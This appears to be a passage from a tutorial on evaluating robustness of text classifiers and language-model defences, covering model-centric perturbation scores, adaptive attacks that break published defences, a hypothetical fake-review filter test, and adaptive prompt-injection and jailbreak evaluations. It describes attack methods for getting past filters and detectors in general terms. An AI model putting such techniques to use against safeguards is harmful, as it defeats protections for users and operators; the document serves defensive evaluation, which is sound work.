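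Removing the limits on the attack is a useful check that does carry over. An attack that can make unlimited changes should always succeed, if only by turning the input into an example of another class. DeepWordBug's near-zero scores on spam could mean that the filter was robust or that the search was stuck, and loosening the limits would help show which. Most texts produced this way are invalid, so the check tests the attack software, not the model.

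Language-model researchers have repeated the early mistakes of image research. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### Evaluation centred on the model

Some of the researchers who built Advbench later took a different approach. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) use attacks to examine how a model handles eight kinds of altered text, which they call robustness dimensions. People checked 50 successful examples for each kind of change at each strength, and counted an example as valid if its label and the meaning of its decisive words were both unchanged.

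| Dimension | What changes | Valid at degree 0.1 | Valid at degree 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Letters go missing, move or repeat | 94% | 6% |
| Glyph | Look-alike characters replace letters | 98% | 86% |
| Phonetic | Words have new spellings that sound the same | 100% | 100% |
| Synonym | Near-synonyms from a word database replace words | 32% | 14% |
| Contextual | Words suggested by a language model replace words | 44% | 20% |
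| Inflection | Word endings change, as in "comedy" to "comedies" | 100% | 98% |
| Syntax | The sentence has a new structure | 28% | 2% |
| Distraction | Irrelevant text follows the sentence | 94% | 82% |

The degree measures how much of the text has changed. It is the share of characters changed in the first three rows, the share of words changed in the next three, and the distance between sentence vectors in the last two, so a degree of 0.1 isn't the same amount of change in every row. The first three rows show the version meant to imitate attackers. A milder version, meant to imitate ordinary users, changes only one character in each altered word, and 82% of its typo examples were still valid at a degree of 0.5.

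At each degree, the framework creates at least 100 altered versions of each input and computes two scores. The *average* score is the share of versions that the model gets right, averaged over inputs. The *worst-case* score is the share of inputs for which the model gets every version right. The two scores can differ widely, because a model that rarely gets any one version wrong is still likely to get at least one of 100 wrong.

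Chen and colleagues then combine the scores for different degrees. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ be the scores from the highest degree to the lowest. The combined score starts at $V_1 = \theta_1$ and continues

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

With five degrees and their choice of $\beta = 0.5$, the lowest degree gets half the weight and the next lowest a quarter. They favour low degrees because lightly altered texts are more likely to be valid. However, their advice on choosing $\beta$ seems backwards. They recommend a smaller value for high-stakes uses to emphasise heavily altered texts, but in this formula a smaller $\beta$ puts more weight on lightly altered ones.

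Chen and colleagues also use the same weights for every dimension, which fits poorly with their own validity checks. If a model failed equally often at all five degrees, nearly 100% of its weighted failures on inflection would be valid, but only about 34% of those on synonyms would be. As a better method for future work, they suggest weighting each score by the share of examples that people judged valid.

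An experiment applied the framework to two sizes of RoBERTa, using 1,000 texts each from SST-2, AGNews and Jigsaw. On SST-2, a few typos had little effect on the smaller model's average score, but its worst-case score fell sharply even at a degree of 0.05. The larger model did better on all eight dimensions. This may partly reflect its higher accuracy on unaltered text, which the experiment did not separate from robustness. At high degrees, most attacks brought the worst-case score close to zero, so only the average score could still distinguish models.

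Attacks guided by the model's confidence scores did more damage on average than attacks that followed fixed rules, but less in the worst case. Chen and colleagues think this is because the guided attacks change only the words ranked as important, so they include fewer kinds of edit.

This type of evaluation shows a developer which kinds of changed text a model handles badly. An evaluation centred on a specific attacker shows how often that attacker would succeed against a particular system and what resources the attacks would take. The two can rank models differently. For example, if one model scores 90 on seven kinds of change and 10 on an eighth, and another scores 60 on all eight, the first has the higher average, 80 against 60, and may well serve ordinary users better. But an attacker who is free to choose will use the eighth kind of change, so the second model is safer against that attacker.

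The framework has not yet shown that it can compare defences, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

### A worked design: a filter for fake reviews

In a hypothetical example, a marketplace wants to choose between two defences for the filter that blocks fake product reviews. The attacker is a seller who wants to get favourable reviews of a product published and convince shoppers with them. The seller knows how the filter works but sees only whether a review is published. The seller may rewrite a review freely, because any convincing recommendation serves this goal.

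The test allows 10, 100 or 1,000 submissions per review. Ten represents a seller working by hand, and 1,000 represents a seller with software and many accounts.

One defence retrains the filter on altered fake reviews, and the other adds a detector that blocks unusual wording. Two testers spend a week adapting an attack to each defence, so that both face equally determined attackers. They attack the retrained filter with kinds of edit that were absent from its training, and they try to get past the detector by starting from fluent rewrites instead of misspellings.

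The marketplace tests both defences on the same 1,000 fake reviews, which both block in their original wording. It also runs them on 10,000 genuine reviews that were not used to set the thresholds, and allows each defence to block at most 1% of these. The retrained filter meets this limit, but the detector blocks 4% at its developer's threshold. The marketplace therefore loosens the detector until it also blocks 1%, then runs the whole attack again.

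People then check up to 200 published reviews for each defence and budget. These are mixed with genuine reviews, and the readers don't know which defence each one came from. A success is valid if at least two of three readers say that the review recommends the product and that they would believe a customer wrote it.

| Submissions allowed | Retrained filter: published | Detector at 4% false alarms: published | Detector at 1% false alarms: published | Retrained filter: published and valid | Detector at 1% false alarms: published and valid |
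|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 22% | 9% | 20% | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 35% | 20.0% | 28.0% |

With 1,000 submissions, the raw attack success rate against the detector is half that against the retrained filter, but the detector is the worse defence after both corrections. Half of the reviews that got past the retrained filter were garbled or no longer recommended the product. The detector blocked most garbled text, so 80% of the reviews that got past it were usable.

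Either correction alone would have left the detector ahead. With equal false-alarm rates but no human checks, 35% of reviews are published with the detector, compared with 40%. With only the human checks, the rates would be 16% and 20% if 80% of the detector's failures at the original threshold were also valid.

The comparison also depends on the submission budget. The defences perform equally well at 10 submissions, and the gap at 100 could be due to chance. The gap at 1,000 is 8 points, or about 3.6 standard errors when the standard error includes the uncertainty from checking only a sample of the successes.

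The design has a weakness that favours the retrained filter. The attack stops as soon as a review is published, even if the text is useless, whereas a real seller would read the result and try again. The check discarded 20 points of successes against the retrained filter and 7 points against the detector. If further attempts would have produced a usable version for a share $s$ of those reviews, the defences would be level when

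$$20 + 20s = 28 + 7s,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.62$. The marketplace should therefore resume the attack on the discarded reviews, within the same budget, and check the new texts. It should also train each defence with several seeds and repeat the test on another product category before choosing.

### When the requirements conflict

Realism often makes labels less exact. The review filter needs human judges, who will sometimes disagree, whereas PasswordMatch has exact labels but no plausible attacker. A marketplace choosing a filter needs the realistic test and has to accept some uncertainty in the labels, while a researcher comparing search methods would do better with exact ones. As a possible compromise for assistants, Rando and colleagues mention studying jailbreaks under artificial limits, such as a fixed length for the text the attacker adds. Such limits make attacks comparable, but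 a judge would still have to decide whether an answer is harmful.

Adaptive attacks are hard to repeat and compare. If a different person designs the attack for each defence, the scores also reflect those people's skill and effort. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across the twelve defences, partly because they followed each defence's original test procedure. One remedy is to run every adapted attack against every defence and report the worst case for each input. Testers can also save the successful attack texts as a static set for testing later models.

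Strong attacks can also make it hard to see differences between defences. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, rather than how hard it was to break. Their results answer that question clearly, but the attack success rates were too close to the maximum to show which defence is better. Ranking the defences would require giving the attacker less computing power.

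Limited budgets also force compromises in test design. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested defences for agents on AgentDojo in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measuring how many jobs the agent completed with and without an attack. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from 40, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases was too expensive.

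With 40 cases, a score near 42% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. He et al. also describe the 40 as a vulnerable subset, so some of the increase may come from easier cases rather than better attacks. The static attacks' results on the same 40 cases would have shown how much of the increase came from easier cases.

When money is short, cutting the number of tasks is usually better than giving up adaptive attacks. Testing on fewer tasks narrows the claim a researcher can make, but a weak attack can make even the narrow claim false. If a defence is too expensive to attack properly, the researcher can say so. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) covers a set of jailbreak defences and reports only results from attackers who know the defence they face. It also names the one defence that was too expensive to attack adaptively.
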